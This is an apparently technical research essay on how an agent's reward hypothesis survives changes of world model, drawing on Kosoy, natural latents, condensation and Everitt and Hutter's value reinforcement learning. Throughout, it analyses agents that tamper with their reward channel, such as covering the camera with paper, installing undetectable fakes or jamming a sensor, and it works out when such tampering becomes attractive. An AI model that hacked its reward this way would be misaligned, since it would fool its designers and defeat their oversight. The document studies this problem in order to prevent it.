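The agent starts in a state worth 1/2 and has two actions. At every step, one action leads to a state $s_+$ worth 1 and the other to a state $s_-$ worth 0. The agent considers it equally likely that either action is the good one. It always receives the same blank observation, so it can never find out, and it expects 1/2 at every step. With a discount of 0.9, a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for $0.9^n$ of its value. The agent's expected total and the total for an agent that knows which action is which are

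$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}0.9^{n}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=5\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac{1}{2}+\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}0.9^{n}\cdot 1=9.5$$

The first agent will never close this gap, although it can undo any move it makes and knows what each state is worth. Kosoy compares it to someone who cares about the Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same whether or not the monster exists.

One could replace the hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it. The agent's expected total would stay at 5, but the better-informed agent's total would also be 5, because the estimate doesn't reflect which action is good. The gap between them would disappear only because the new reward doesn't measure it.

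The example also matters for changes of ontology, because the states $s_+$ and $s_-$ are only labels in a model. A new model could swap the labels and make the same predictions, and then no evidence would show that the agent had begun to pursue the wrong state.

### States defined by their observable consequences

Kosoy solves this by giving rewards only to states that differ in some way the agent could observe. She calls these instrumental states and builds them up one step at a time. With no steps left, there is only one instrumental state. With each added step, an instrumental state specifies, for every action, the probability of each observation and the shorter instrumental state that follows it. Continuing without limit gives a complete account of what the agent would observe whatever it did.

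Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two such accounts, and write $\mu\pi$ for the probabilities of the different histories if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from $\mu$. Then

$$\mu=\nu\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mu\pi=\nu\pi\ \text{ for every policy }\pi$$

Since no policy can tell $s_+$ from $s_-$, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

An instrumental reward function $R$ assigns a number to each instrumental state and has to meet two conditions. One is that it must respect lotteries:

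$$R(p\mu+(1-p)\nu)=p\,R(\mu)+(1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

Suppose the agent is in state $\mu$ with probability $p$ and otherwise in state $\nu$. Whatever it does, the agent cannot distinguish this lottery from a single state that behaves like the mixture, so that state's reward must equal the lottery's expected reward.

This excludes some rewards that look reasonable. Suppose the agent can read either the camera or the data cable, each of which gives 0 or 1, but reading one destroys the other. The designers want a reward of 1 when the two numbers match and 0 otherwise. A fair lottery between "both 0" and "both 1" gives a 50% chance of a 1 on whichever instrument the agent reads, and so does a fair lottery between the two mismatched cases. The first lottery should be worth 1 and the second 0, but no experiment can distinguish them, so no instrumental reward function can give them these values.

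The other condition is continuity. If two environments look the same for the first $n$ steps, whatever the agent does, their rewards must get closer together as $n$ grows. A difference that would take a million steps to show up can therefore have only a slight effect on the reward.

### Reward as the result of an experiment

Kosoy's Theorem 1 gives another way to describe the same rewards. Let $\pi$ now be an experiment, meaning a policy that can also choose to stop, and that sooner or later does so with probability 1 in every environment. Let $r$ be a bounded scoring rule that gives a number to each finished history $h$. The expected score is

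$$R^{\pi}_{r}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu\pi}[r(h)]$$

By the theorem, every function of this form is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, for any instrumental reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment $\pi$ and a scoring rule $r$, with scores between −2 and 2, such that $R=R^{\pi}_{r}$. So an instrumental reward is always the expected score of some experiment that ends. A single run gives an estimate that is right on average but can fall outside the reward's range, for example at 1.7.

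The estimate concerns the state at the start of the experiment, which the experiment may ruin. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent that wants paperclips pulls levers to control machinery inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but this makes the machinery thrash and wreck the metal. To have paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from occasional looks. The reward depends on the paperclips even while the agent can't see them.

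An agent can also learn to do well with such rewards, at least in some settings. Kosoy proves this for an agent that sees which state it is in but does not know what the state means. The proof assumes that the agent can always recover from its mistakes and that its experiments have limited expected length. The agent alternates between ordinary work and experiments. As it gives more weight to the distant future, its average loss per step compared with a fully informed agent approaches zero. In the example with the blank observation, however, the average loss stays near a half. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, also studies agents that cannot always observe their rewards.

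### One reward for every model

Suppose a model has states $S$ and rules $T$ for how they change and what the agent observes. For each state $s$, the agent can calculate what the model predicts under every policy. Call the resulting instrumental state $I_T(s)$. The reward in that model is then

$$R_T(s)=R(I_T(s))$$

The designers choose $R$ once, and this formula gives a table of rewards for any model the agent adopts later. Renaming the states doesn't change their rewards, because the predictions are the same. If a new model splits carbon into isotopes, carbon-12 and carbon-13 can get different rewards only if some experiment distinguishes them and $R$ depends on its result. If the agent replaces atoms with quantum fields, it calculates the predicted observations from the fields, without having to work out which new state corresponds to which old one.

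The table can still change when the agent corrects a mistake. Kosoy describes a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the balls apart but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can do an experiment to find out. Suppose it gets 1 for putting the heavier ball in the left bin and at first believes that silver is heavier. "Gold on the left" is then worth 0. After the robot weighs the balls and learns that gold is heavier, the same state is worth 1. The reward was for weight both times, though someone who compared only the two tables would think it had changed.

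The method assumes that the agent keeps the same actions and observations. If the designers add a cable to an agent that had only a camera, the old experiment still works but does not use the cable, so differences that only the cable could reveal will not affect the reward until someone revises the experiment.

### The camera behind a sheet of paper

Suppose again that the agent has only a camera. Let $B$ be the number on the box and $C$ the camera's reading, each either 0 or 1. De Blanc's procedure tended to treat the case $B=0, C=1$ as a high number.

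If a removable sheet causes the false reading, then $B=0,C=1$ and $B=1,C=1$ are different instrumental states. The agent could take the sheet away and see a 0 in one case and a 1 in the other. The designers can therefore choose an experiment that clears the lens before it reads the number. Assuming that the number on the box does not change during the experiment, three possible rewards are:

| Situation | Read the camera | Clear the lens, then read | The same, but score 0 if the lens won't clear |
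|---|---|---|---|
| Box at 1, clear view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box at 0, loose sheet showing 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box at 0, glued sheet showing 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Box at 0, perfect and permanent fake showing 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns are instrumental reward functions. The left one is fully proximal, so avoiding translation does not by itself make a reward distal. The right one handles every form of tampering the agent could detect, but it also gives 0 to a world where the box displays 1 behind a glued sheet.

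No reward of this kind can help in the bottom row. By stipulation, nothing the agent could do would distinguish the fake from a real box at 1, so the two are the same instrumental state. An agent that could install such a fake would gain as much as by raising the number on the box. Because of continuity, it would gain nearly as much from a fake that it could expose only after a very long investigation.

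Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's record as well as its instrumental state. Such a reward could give a score of 0 to any situation the agent reached by installing a fake. But if the agent lost the record, it might never be able to estimate the reward again. This class of rewards is also so permissive that every policy is optimal for some reward in it.

An instrumental reward can therefore be about the number on the box even when the agent isn't looking at it or the camera shows something else. It is distal only as far as some experiment could reveal. An agent that learned its reward hypothesis from experience with a clear lens would still have no evidence for one column over another, but whichever it adopted would keep its meaning when the agent's world model later changed.

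### Death, and rewards that began in one ontology

If an agent receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, all the ways the world could be after its destruction form one instrumental state and get the same reward. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that could save a person by blocking bullets with its body. Once the robot is destroyed, its reward is the same whether the person escapes or dies, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer a sacrifice that saves the person over one that doesn't.

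Kosoy considers treating the dead agent as a ghost that still sees the world but can't affect it. She thinks this is too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. She prefers to let an outside adviser guide the agent around irreversible steps and to allow different rewards for different states after its death. But the rewards for those states would again depend on labels in a model, so the translation problem would return for everything after the agent dies.

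Another limit applies when designers start with a reward in one ontology and want to turn it into an instrumental reward. Each old state corresponds to an instrumental state, so the old reward determines $R$ for those states and their mixtures. There are usually many ways to extend $R$ to the other instrumental states. Sometimes no instrumental reward matches the old one, as when two old states have the same observable consequences but different rewards. Kosoy doesn't know whether de Blanc's translations give a reward that meets her conditions and sees no reason why they should.

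Kosoy suggests choosing the extension that changes as little as possible from one instrumental state to another, but there may be several. She also suggests choosing the one whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest program. This second rule seems risky for the box. If the lens is always clear in the old model, "read the camera" and "clear the lens, then read" give the same result in every old state. The first program is probably shorter, in which case the rule would select the proximal reward. She leaves the choice of rule to future research.

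### Latent variables that any good model determines

Another way to make translation unnecessary, or at least easy, is to state the reward in terms of latent variables that any reasonable new model will also determine. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which variables have this property. Their work is part of research on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many different minds in the same environment would use roughly the same concepts. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so a baby must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. This suggests that concepts often converge but does not guarantee it, since two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal parts.

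Wentworth and Lorell's result is about two agents, but it applies equally well to one agent before and after it changes its model. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what the models predict, such as two regions of a gas. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
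- *Redundancy:* either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any sizeable region, and once you know it, the motion of molecules in one region gives you almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

Suppose the old model has a natural latent $\Lambda_{old}$ and the new model has any latent $\Lambda_{new}$ that meets the mediation condition. The theorem states that $\Lambda_{old}$ is then a function of $\Lambda_{new}$, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ each contain all the information about $\Lambda_{old}$, and in the new model they share information only through $\Lambda_{new}$. That function is the translation map the agent needs to carry over its reward.

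For example, suppose the agent's old latent was the number on the box, which it could read from either the camera or the cable. Its new latent has four values, one for each combination of number (0 or 1) and light (bright or dim). The new latent still explains everything that the camera and cable have in common, and the agent recovers the old latent by ignoring the light.

No other latents have this guarantee. The new model could always use $X_1$ itself as its latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. For the guarantee to hold, the old latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, also a function of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

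### The approximate form, and what the models must share

Real instruments make mistakes, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let $\epsilon_{red}$ be the uncertainty about the old latent that remains after seeing either part alone, measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Let $\epsilon_{med}$ measure how far the new latent falls short of mediation. Then the uncertainty about the old latent once the new one is known satisfies

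$$H(\Lambda_{old}\mid\Lambda_{new})\le\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}$$

In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The old latent is whether the first batch was mostly heads or mostly tails, and the new latent is the coin's bias. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the old latent. The two batches are also exactly independent given the bias, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the old latent.

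The guarantee is much weaker for single readings from poor instruments. If the number on the box is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the camera is right 95% of the time, one reading leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the number. Under the theorem, the translation could then lose up to 0.57 of the number's one bit of information, even with a better cable. With five independent readings from each instrument, this limit falls below 0.03 bits. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping many small observations into two large ones.

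The two models must assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$ and divide the observations into those parts in the same way, but they may differ in everything else. This condition is reasonable when a new theory keeps the old one's successful predictions, but agents often change their model because the old predictions failed. The theorem gives no guarantee where the predictions differ, such as on how often a sheet of paper will make the camera's reading differ from the cable's.

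A useful natural latent may also not exist. An exact one requires that you can work out some quantity from either of the two parts, and that the parts are independent once you know it. Demski describes depression as five symptoms that reinforce one another. Depression in this sense probably doesn't qualify, because no single symptom reveals the state of the whole. Two agents that have the same natural latent still have to work out which word or variable refers to it.

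### Whether the camera's number is just as natural

On ordinary days $B$ and $C$ are equal, so if one is a natural latent, the other is too. More generally, the theorem implies that two natural latents over the same parts are functions of each other. The theorem would preserve either reward hypothesis through a change of model, but it gives no reason to prefer the one about the box.

Occasional tampering need not break the tie between $B$ and $C$. Suppose that $B$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that on 1% of days, whatever the box displays, a sheet of paper makes the camera record the opposite number. Let $X_1$ be the camera's reading and $X_2$ the reading of a perfect cable from the box's memory. $X_1$ determines $C$ exactly and $X_2$ determines $B$ exactly, and each leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other number. Each number also mediates perfectly between the two readings,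 so $B$ and $C$ are still equally natural.

Adding more readings does break the tie, but the result depends on which readings we add:

| Readings | Failure of mediation for $B$ | Failure of mediation for $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, one cable | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One camera, two cables | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |
| One camera, the wire that carries its number, one cable | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

Knowing $C$ does not fully explain why two cables agree on days with a sheet, so extra routes to the box favour the distal hypothesis, much as in the test based on Dretske. But knowing $B$ doesn't explain why the camera and its wire agree, so each stage of the reward channel between the camera and the agent favours the proximal hypothesis if we count it as a separate reading, and the theorem doesn't determine which stages to count.

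A translation that is nearly perfect on past data may still lead the agent to tamper. On these figures, $B$ and $C$ determine each other to within 0.08 bits, which is very accurate by most standards. That error includes every day on which the two hypotheses disagree, and it is small only because sheets of paper are rare. An agent that wanted a high $C$ could put one up every day.

### Condensation

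Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation extends the idea from one shared variable to a whole system of concepts. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whichever questions the visitor asks. Information that bears on several questions should therefore go in one notebook with several tags, and these shared notebooks serve as latent variables.

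Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic. There is one bit of information for the topic and one for each choice of word. Suppose someone asks for the first two words:

| How the information is stored | Bits fetched | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each word separately, topic included | 4 | 3 |
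| Topic once, tagged for all three words | 3 | 3 |
| Topic tagged only for words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 |

In the top and bottom rows, the clerk fetches the topic twice. The middle row is a perfect condensation because it has no waste on this question or any other.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same data must largely agree. For any group of observed variables, the latents in either condensation that bear on every variable in the group, including those that also bear on variables outside it, together determine the corresponding set in the other. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement of two natural latents is the special case in which a single latent bears on all the observed variables. They also give the conditions for a perfect condensation, including the familiar one that each observed variable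 must by itself determine every latent that bears on it.

For the box, condensation describes the situation better but gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Suppose there are two readings from the camera's side and two from the cable's, with a misleading sheet on 1% of days as before. One notebook with all four tags could contain $B$, and another, with the camera's tags, could record whether there is a sheet. Alternatively, the shared notebook could contain $C$, and the one about the sheet could have the cable's tags. The first arrangement wastes 0.08 bits on questions about the camera alone, and the second wastes the same amount on questions about the cable alone. They are equally good, so a reward that depends on "whatever all the readings have in common" could be about either number.

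Latents may also fail to match one to one. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step. Two people can summarise the same walk by its values at different moments. Their latents differ, but a few of one person's latents are enough to estimate each of the other's quite well. This would suffice for a reward hypothesis, because a translation map can combine several new variables. Eisenstat expects more trouble with scenes where large and small features blend into each other, such as a tree and its branches.

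There is little evidence yet about how the theory applies to trained systems. Kirchner computed the score for concepts extracted from GPT-2 small, an early language model. On openings of children's stories, a method that looks for rarely active features did better than one that looks for the broadest patterns. The second method did better when the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first. Kirchner has not tested the agreement theorem itself, and suggests checking whether two separately trained sets of features contain the same concepts.

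Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but criticizes it for ignoring how much computation is needed and counting only how much text the clerk fetches. He also finds it hard to justify the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, except by the results it makes possible. His third criticism is that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. A commenter on his essay complains more broadly that mathematical theories of alignment make doubtful assumptions, which narrow their theorems in ways that make them easy to misread.

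For anchoring, the most important assumption in both condensation and natural latents is that two agents already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Both theories try to show that such agents will also share many abstract concepts, as Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and Relevance*. The agents need to agree that the variables exist, but not on every question about them. However, dividing experience into variables is already part of an ontology. An agent whose new model groups the camera, the wire and the memory cell into one reading may find $B$ the more natural latent, while an agent that lists them separately may find $C$ more natural.

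## Working out whether the hypothesis shifts toward the reward signal

An agent that learns from reward may treat its reward hypothesis like any other belief and reassess it whenever its world model changes. The agent then has two competing hypotheses: reward equals the number on the box, $B$ (the distal hypothesis), or the number the camera records, $C$ (the proximal hypothesis). A change of ontology can move the agent from $B$ to $C$ by letting it explain old data that it had dismissed, by dividing the distal hypothesis into many less probable versions, or by making the proximal hypothesis shorter to describe. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment or example.

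### Refitting old data

Suppose both numbers are always 0 or 1, and the agent reads the box's memory through a reliable cable while its reward comes through the camera. Its old model has only one number, $V$, which it takes from the cable. In 997 of 1,000 past rounds, the reward matched $V$. In the other three, a scrap of paper had blown across the lens, and the reward matched the camera's reading instead. The old model had no camera in it, so the agent treated these rounds as noise with a rate of 0.3%.

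Once the agent learns about cameras, it can go back to its record with the hypothesis that reward equals $C$. This predicts every reward exactly, so it gives the rewards a probability of 1. The distal hypothesis, with its noise, gives them a probability of

$$0.997^{997}\times 0.003^{3}\approx 1.35\times 10^{-9}$$

This record is about 29 bits less likely under the distal hypothesis than under the proximal one, where each bit is a factor of two. An agent that used to favour the distal hypothesis by a thousand to one would now favour the proximal one by about 740,000 to one. If the proximal hypothesis were given the same noise rate as the distal one, the gap would still be 25 bits.

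The three odd rounds account for most of this, at more than 8 bits each. If the lens had stayed clear, both hypotheses would fit perfectly, and splitting $V$ into $B$ and $C$ would not change their relative probability. Refinement changes it only by letting the agent use evidence that it already had but could not interpret. An agent that had thrown its record away could not refit at all. Designers can estimate the danger by counting the rounds in which the reward channel failed.

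The allowance for noise protects the distal hypothesis for a while. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) considers an agent who is unsure which of several causal models is right, where each model includes a variable for her utility. If she initially gave the true model zero probability, she may observe something that all her models ruled out, and Bayes' rule then doesn't determine what she should believe. An agent certain that reward equals $V$ exactly would be in this position after the first scrap of paper.

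The 29 bits are evidence against the claim that the agent's reward always equals $B$, but not against the claim that the reward is a report about $B$ from a fallible camera, because that claim predicts the same three errors as the proximal hypothesis. Depending on what it uses the reward for, an agent could accept the evidence, expect its future rewards to follow $C$, and still aim at $B$.

### Splitting the distal hypothesis

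Now suppose there were no odd rounds. The agent gives the distal hypothesis a probability of 0.90 and the proximal one 0.10. Then it learns some electronics and finds that "the number on the box" could mean any of ten quantities, such as the stored value, the lit segments or the stored value averaged over a minute. If these are equally likely, each version of the distal hypothesis gets 0.09. The proximal hypothesis keeps its 0.10 and becomes the most likely single hypothesis, although the agent has gained no evidence against the distal hypothesis.

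This may or may not change what the agent does. Suppose honest work would raise the number on the box to 0.7, whichever of the ten quantities we measure. Holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera would leave the box at 0.4 but make the camera read 0.9.

| Plan | Value if reward equals any version of $B$ | Value if reward equals $C$ | Average, at 0.90 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
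| Hold up the sheet | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

An agent that acts on its single most likely hypothesis works before the split and holds up the sheet after it. An agent that averages over all its hypotheses works both before and after the split, and would switch to holding up the sheet only if the total probability of the distal versions fell below 0.4. AIXI averages in this way. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, it plans with the whole mixture of hypotheses that its evidence has not ruled out.

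Averaging stops working if the ten versions have incompatible best plans. Suppose each version's best plan is worth 1 if that version is true and 0 otherwise. Each of these plans then has an average value of 0.09, while a plan worth 1 under the proximal hypothesis averages 0.10, so the averaging agent would choose the proximal plan too. A compromise plan worth only 0.12 under every distal version would be enough to prevent this, since it would average 0.108.

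Another agent uses Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method: it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts on it for a while. It picks the proximal hypothesis 10% of the time both before and after the split, so splitting makes no difference. But in ten independent draws it has a 65% chance of picking the proximal hypothesis at least once, which may be enough if tampering is hard to undo.

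But the signal splits as well. An agent that learns electronics will distinguish the camera's image, the output of the text-recognition software, the voltage on the wire and the value in the memory cell. If the proximal hypothesis divides its 0.10 equally among these four, each gets 0.025, and every version of the distal hypothesis is again more likely than any version of the proximal one. Proximal hypotheses therefore need anchoring just as distal ones do. For example, if the designers move the agent to a new computer, "the value in the memory cell" could mean the old cell or the new one. Whether the most likely hypothesis is distal or proximal may depend only on which end of the reward channel the agent studied first.

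This reply is correct about the physical stages of the signal, but it doesn't cover the number as the agent's program receives it. That number is one of the agent's inputs, which keep their meaning when the ontology changes. Suppose the received number has probability 0.04 and the physical stages share the other 0.06. If each of the ten distal versions then splits into three, each of the resulting thirty gets 0.03, and the received number becomes the most likely candidate. However, this hypothesis is true whatever happens and predicts nothing, so the agent would still need a model of what determines the number before it could plan to raise it.

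### What coherent updating conserves

A more general objection is that the splitting argument describes a mistake by the agent. Drawing finer distinctions cannot make an agent that updates coherently less confident that reward comes from the box, because the ten probabilities of 0.09 still add up to 0.90.

The objection is right about splitting, but it requires every version of the distal hypothesis to keep making predictions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) reports that the most common proposal for handling hypotheses that stop making predictions is, roughly, to ignore them and rescale the predictions of the rest. Suppose that the box's display goes blank, which the distal hypothesis never covered, and that the camera's software reads a blank as 0. Under this proposal, the agent would predict its next reward from the proximal hypothesis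 alone. When the reward arrived, the distal hypothesis would have given it no probability, so the whole 0.90 would be lost. The agent could avoid this by not penalizing a hypothesis for a round in which it makes no prediction.

Coherence also allows the agent's confidence in the distal hypothesis to fall in a way its designers can predict. Before the agent looks at new evidence, the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must equal its present probability. Suppose it gives the distal hypothesis a probability of 0.90 and considers testing it with a sheet of paper. It expects a 90% chance of confirming the hypothesis, which would raise the probability to 1, and a 10% chance of refuting it, which would lower the probability to 0, so the average is 0.90. But the designers know that the wiring makes refutation certain, so the test will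 lower the agent's confidence in the hypothesis.

### How the cost of the proximal hypothesis changes

Many theories of learning give simpler hypotheses more initial weight. In AIXI, an extreme case, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description roughly halves its starting probability. A growing world model can change which reward hypothesis is simpler.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the contrasting example of a program that only plays chess. The program could hypothesize that it gets reward for winning at chess. The proximal alternative is that the program is on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and sends a reward when it evaluates the game as won. Cohen thinks this alternative is so much more complex that a rational program would spend no time on it. It would also be hard to test, because the program would have to send a message to the people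 watching through its choice of pawn moves.

An agent that does useful work may have to understand cameras and computers anyway. Cohen says that the hypothesis about the camera then no longer takes many extra bits to represent. If a model already has a million variables, picking out any one of them takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 20$ bits, whether the variable is a number on a box or a camera's reading.

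| What the model already contains | Bits to add the distal hypothesis | Bits to add the proximal hypothesis | Starting odds for the distal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chessboard | 20 | 10,020 | $2^{10{,}000}$ to 1 |
| Rooms and boxes, but no cameras | 20 | 520 | $2^{500}$ to 1 |
| Rooms, boxes, cameras and computers | 20 | 25 | 32 to 1 |

This makes refitting much more dangerous. At 29 bits per thousand rounds, the proximal hypothesis would need about 17,000 rounds to make up a 500-bit disadvantage, but the first scrap of paper would be enough to make up a 5-bit one.

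The cost can also change the agent's beliefs without any round in which $B$ and $C$ differ. Suppose the agent starts with three possibilities: a simple world without cameras where reward comes from the box (0.90), a richer world with cameras where reward comes from the box (0.06), and the same richer world where reward comes from the camera (0.04). The total probability of the distal hypothesis, that reward comes from the box, is 0.96. Then the agent walks into a shop that sells cameras. This rules out the simple world, so the probability of the box falls to 0.60 and that of the camera rises to 0.40. The update is coherent, because the agent had expected a 90% chance of being in the simple world, where the box is certain, and a 10% chance of falling to 0.60, which averages to 0.96. But the agent has lost more than a third of its confidence in the box by learning that cameras exist, without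 observing anything about where reward comes from.

The size of this effect depends on the language the agent uses to measure simplicity, and no language is uniquely correct. A language with a short word for cameras would favour the proximal hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a known result that a bad choice of starting probabilities can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally. This is usually a criticism of AIXI, but designers might welcome something similar here, because an agent biased strongly enough towards the box hypothesis would never test it. A bias of 5 bits is far too weak for that, and designers would also have to make sure that the bias survived as the model grew.

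The distal hypothesis may also become harder to describe concisely. "The number on the box" is a short description in a model that has boxes, but a model made of particles would need a long definition of which arrangements count. A sensible agent would keep the concept of a box alongside its theory of particles, as people do, and could still use the short description. The danger is greater for an agent that replaces all its everyday concepts.

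### A goal of its own, or a guess about reward

It may seem that an agent with a distal hypothesis would resist this shift. If it now wants a high number on the box, then becoming an agent that holds up sheets of paper would be bad by its present standards, because the number on the box in the example above would be 0.4 instead of 0.7. The agent therefore has reason to keep its aim, like the agents Everitt and colleagues describe, which judge plans by their present reward function.

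This is a good argument about an agent whose utility function is fixed as the number on the box. The agent can improve its predictions by learning that the reward it receives follows the camera, but it will still value the sheet of paper at 0.4. Refitting, splitting and changed cost affect the agent's beliefs about its reward, which don't include its goal. The agent can still go wrong when it translates its goal into a new ontology. A translation map that sends $B=0,C=1$ to $V=1$ would make the goal proximal without changing the agent's confidence in anything.

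The argument fails for an agent that wants reward and merely believes that reward comes from the box. Suppose it gives the box a probability of 0.90 and could lock this belief in by deleting the alternative. It would then work and get 0.7. If it stays open-minded and runs a cheap test, it expects to find a 10% chance of being able to get 0.9, so its expected reward is

$$0.90\times 0.7+0.10\times 0.9=0.72$$

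This agent has a reason not to protect its distal hypothesis. Cohen makes the same point about an agent considering editing its own program to discard a hypothesis that its observations haven't refuted. If that hypothesis was right, he says, the agent "could be leaving all the reward on the table".

Cohen treats "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" as equivalent descriptions. They predict the same behaviour as long as the proximal hypothesis is negligible, but different behaviour when the world model grows. After learning about computers, an agent that just wants to win would go on playing, while an agent that believed reward came from winning would reconsider. Cohen prefers to talk about belief because it makes clear how large a bias the agent needs to keep playing.

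A utility function can be fixed without being distal. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI so that designers can choose its utility function instead of having it maximise reward, and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous function of the agent's history of actions and inputs. A change of ontology cannot affect such a function. But like any reward defined on the history, it would assign the same value to a forged outcome as to the real one if the forgery left no trace in the history.

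Many agents may fall between these two types, with values they haven't fully worked out. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend standard decision theory to such agents and prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. When $V$ splits, an agent like this would want to think about what it had valued in $V$ rather than freeze its reward hypothesis immediately. But the theorem gives it no reason to settle the question using the reward channel, and a few more rounds of reward are a bad substitute for thinking if they come through the camera.

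### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to design an agent that learns its goal from reward without wanting to wirehead, which means taking control of its own reward signal. The agent takes a single action, which leads to a state $s$. A person looks at the state and issues a reward equal to the state's true utility, which the agent does not know. The agent receives this reward through a sensor, which may alter it. The sensor's condition is part of the state.

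The agent has two kinds of belief. It has a probability $P(r\mid s)$ of observing reward $r$ in state $s$, taking into account what the sensor might do. It also has a probability $Q(u)$ for each candidate utility function $u$. Adding up $Q(u)$ for the candidates that give $s$ a value of $r$ yields $Q(r\mid s)$, the probability that the state is really worth $r$. (Everitt and Hutter write $B$ and $C$ for these beliefs, but those letters already stand for the two numbers here.) The agent judges an action by the utility it will expect the result to have once it has seen the reward:

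$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r,u}P(s\mid a)\,P(r\mid s)\,Q(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

Treating reward as evidence about a goal does not, on its own, protect the goal if the agent can choose the evidence. After seeing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the candidate utility functions with $u(s)=r$, so it always concludes that the state is worth exactly the reward it saw. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent chooses the same actions as an ordinary reward maximiser.

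They illustrate this with a chess program that can end up in a neutral position or lose. It has two candidate utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can lose on purpose and jam its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1. It will then be certain that losing is good, and will value the result at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the program prefers to lose. It has chosen evidence that supports the goal it can satisfy most easily.

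Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent to "consistency preserving" actions. An action $a$ qualifies if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the agent thinks the action could lead to,

$$P(r\mid s)=Q(r\mid s)$$

The agent's forecast of the reward it will observe must equal its forecast of what the state is worth. Losing with a jammed sensor violates this condition, because the program is certain to observe a 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1. Losing with a working sensor satisfies it, and its value is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$. The program now prefers the neutral position.

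Their main theorem states that, for an agent restricted in this way, the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}P(s\mid a)\,Q(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by altering it. This works because a consistency-preserving action leaves the agent's expected belief about utility equal to its present belief. The agent can still learn from the particular reward it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing some should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

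The condition does not exclude all tampering. A sensor jammed at 0 passes in the neutral position, because both candidates give that position a value of 0. But to apply the condition, designers only need to be able to query the agent for two probabilities. They don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or work out from the agent's internal state whether its sensor is intact.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea on a toy model with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3, or always report 3. The model had ten candidate utility functions and seven levels of reward, and the agent could pick the state it wanted. An ordinary reward maximiser always picked a state where the sensor reported 3. The restricted agent first worked out its probabilities for the ten candidates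 from two states known to be honest. It then chose among the permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an honest sensor.

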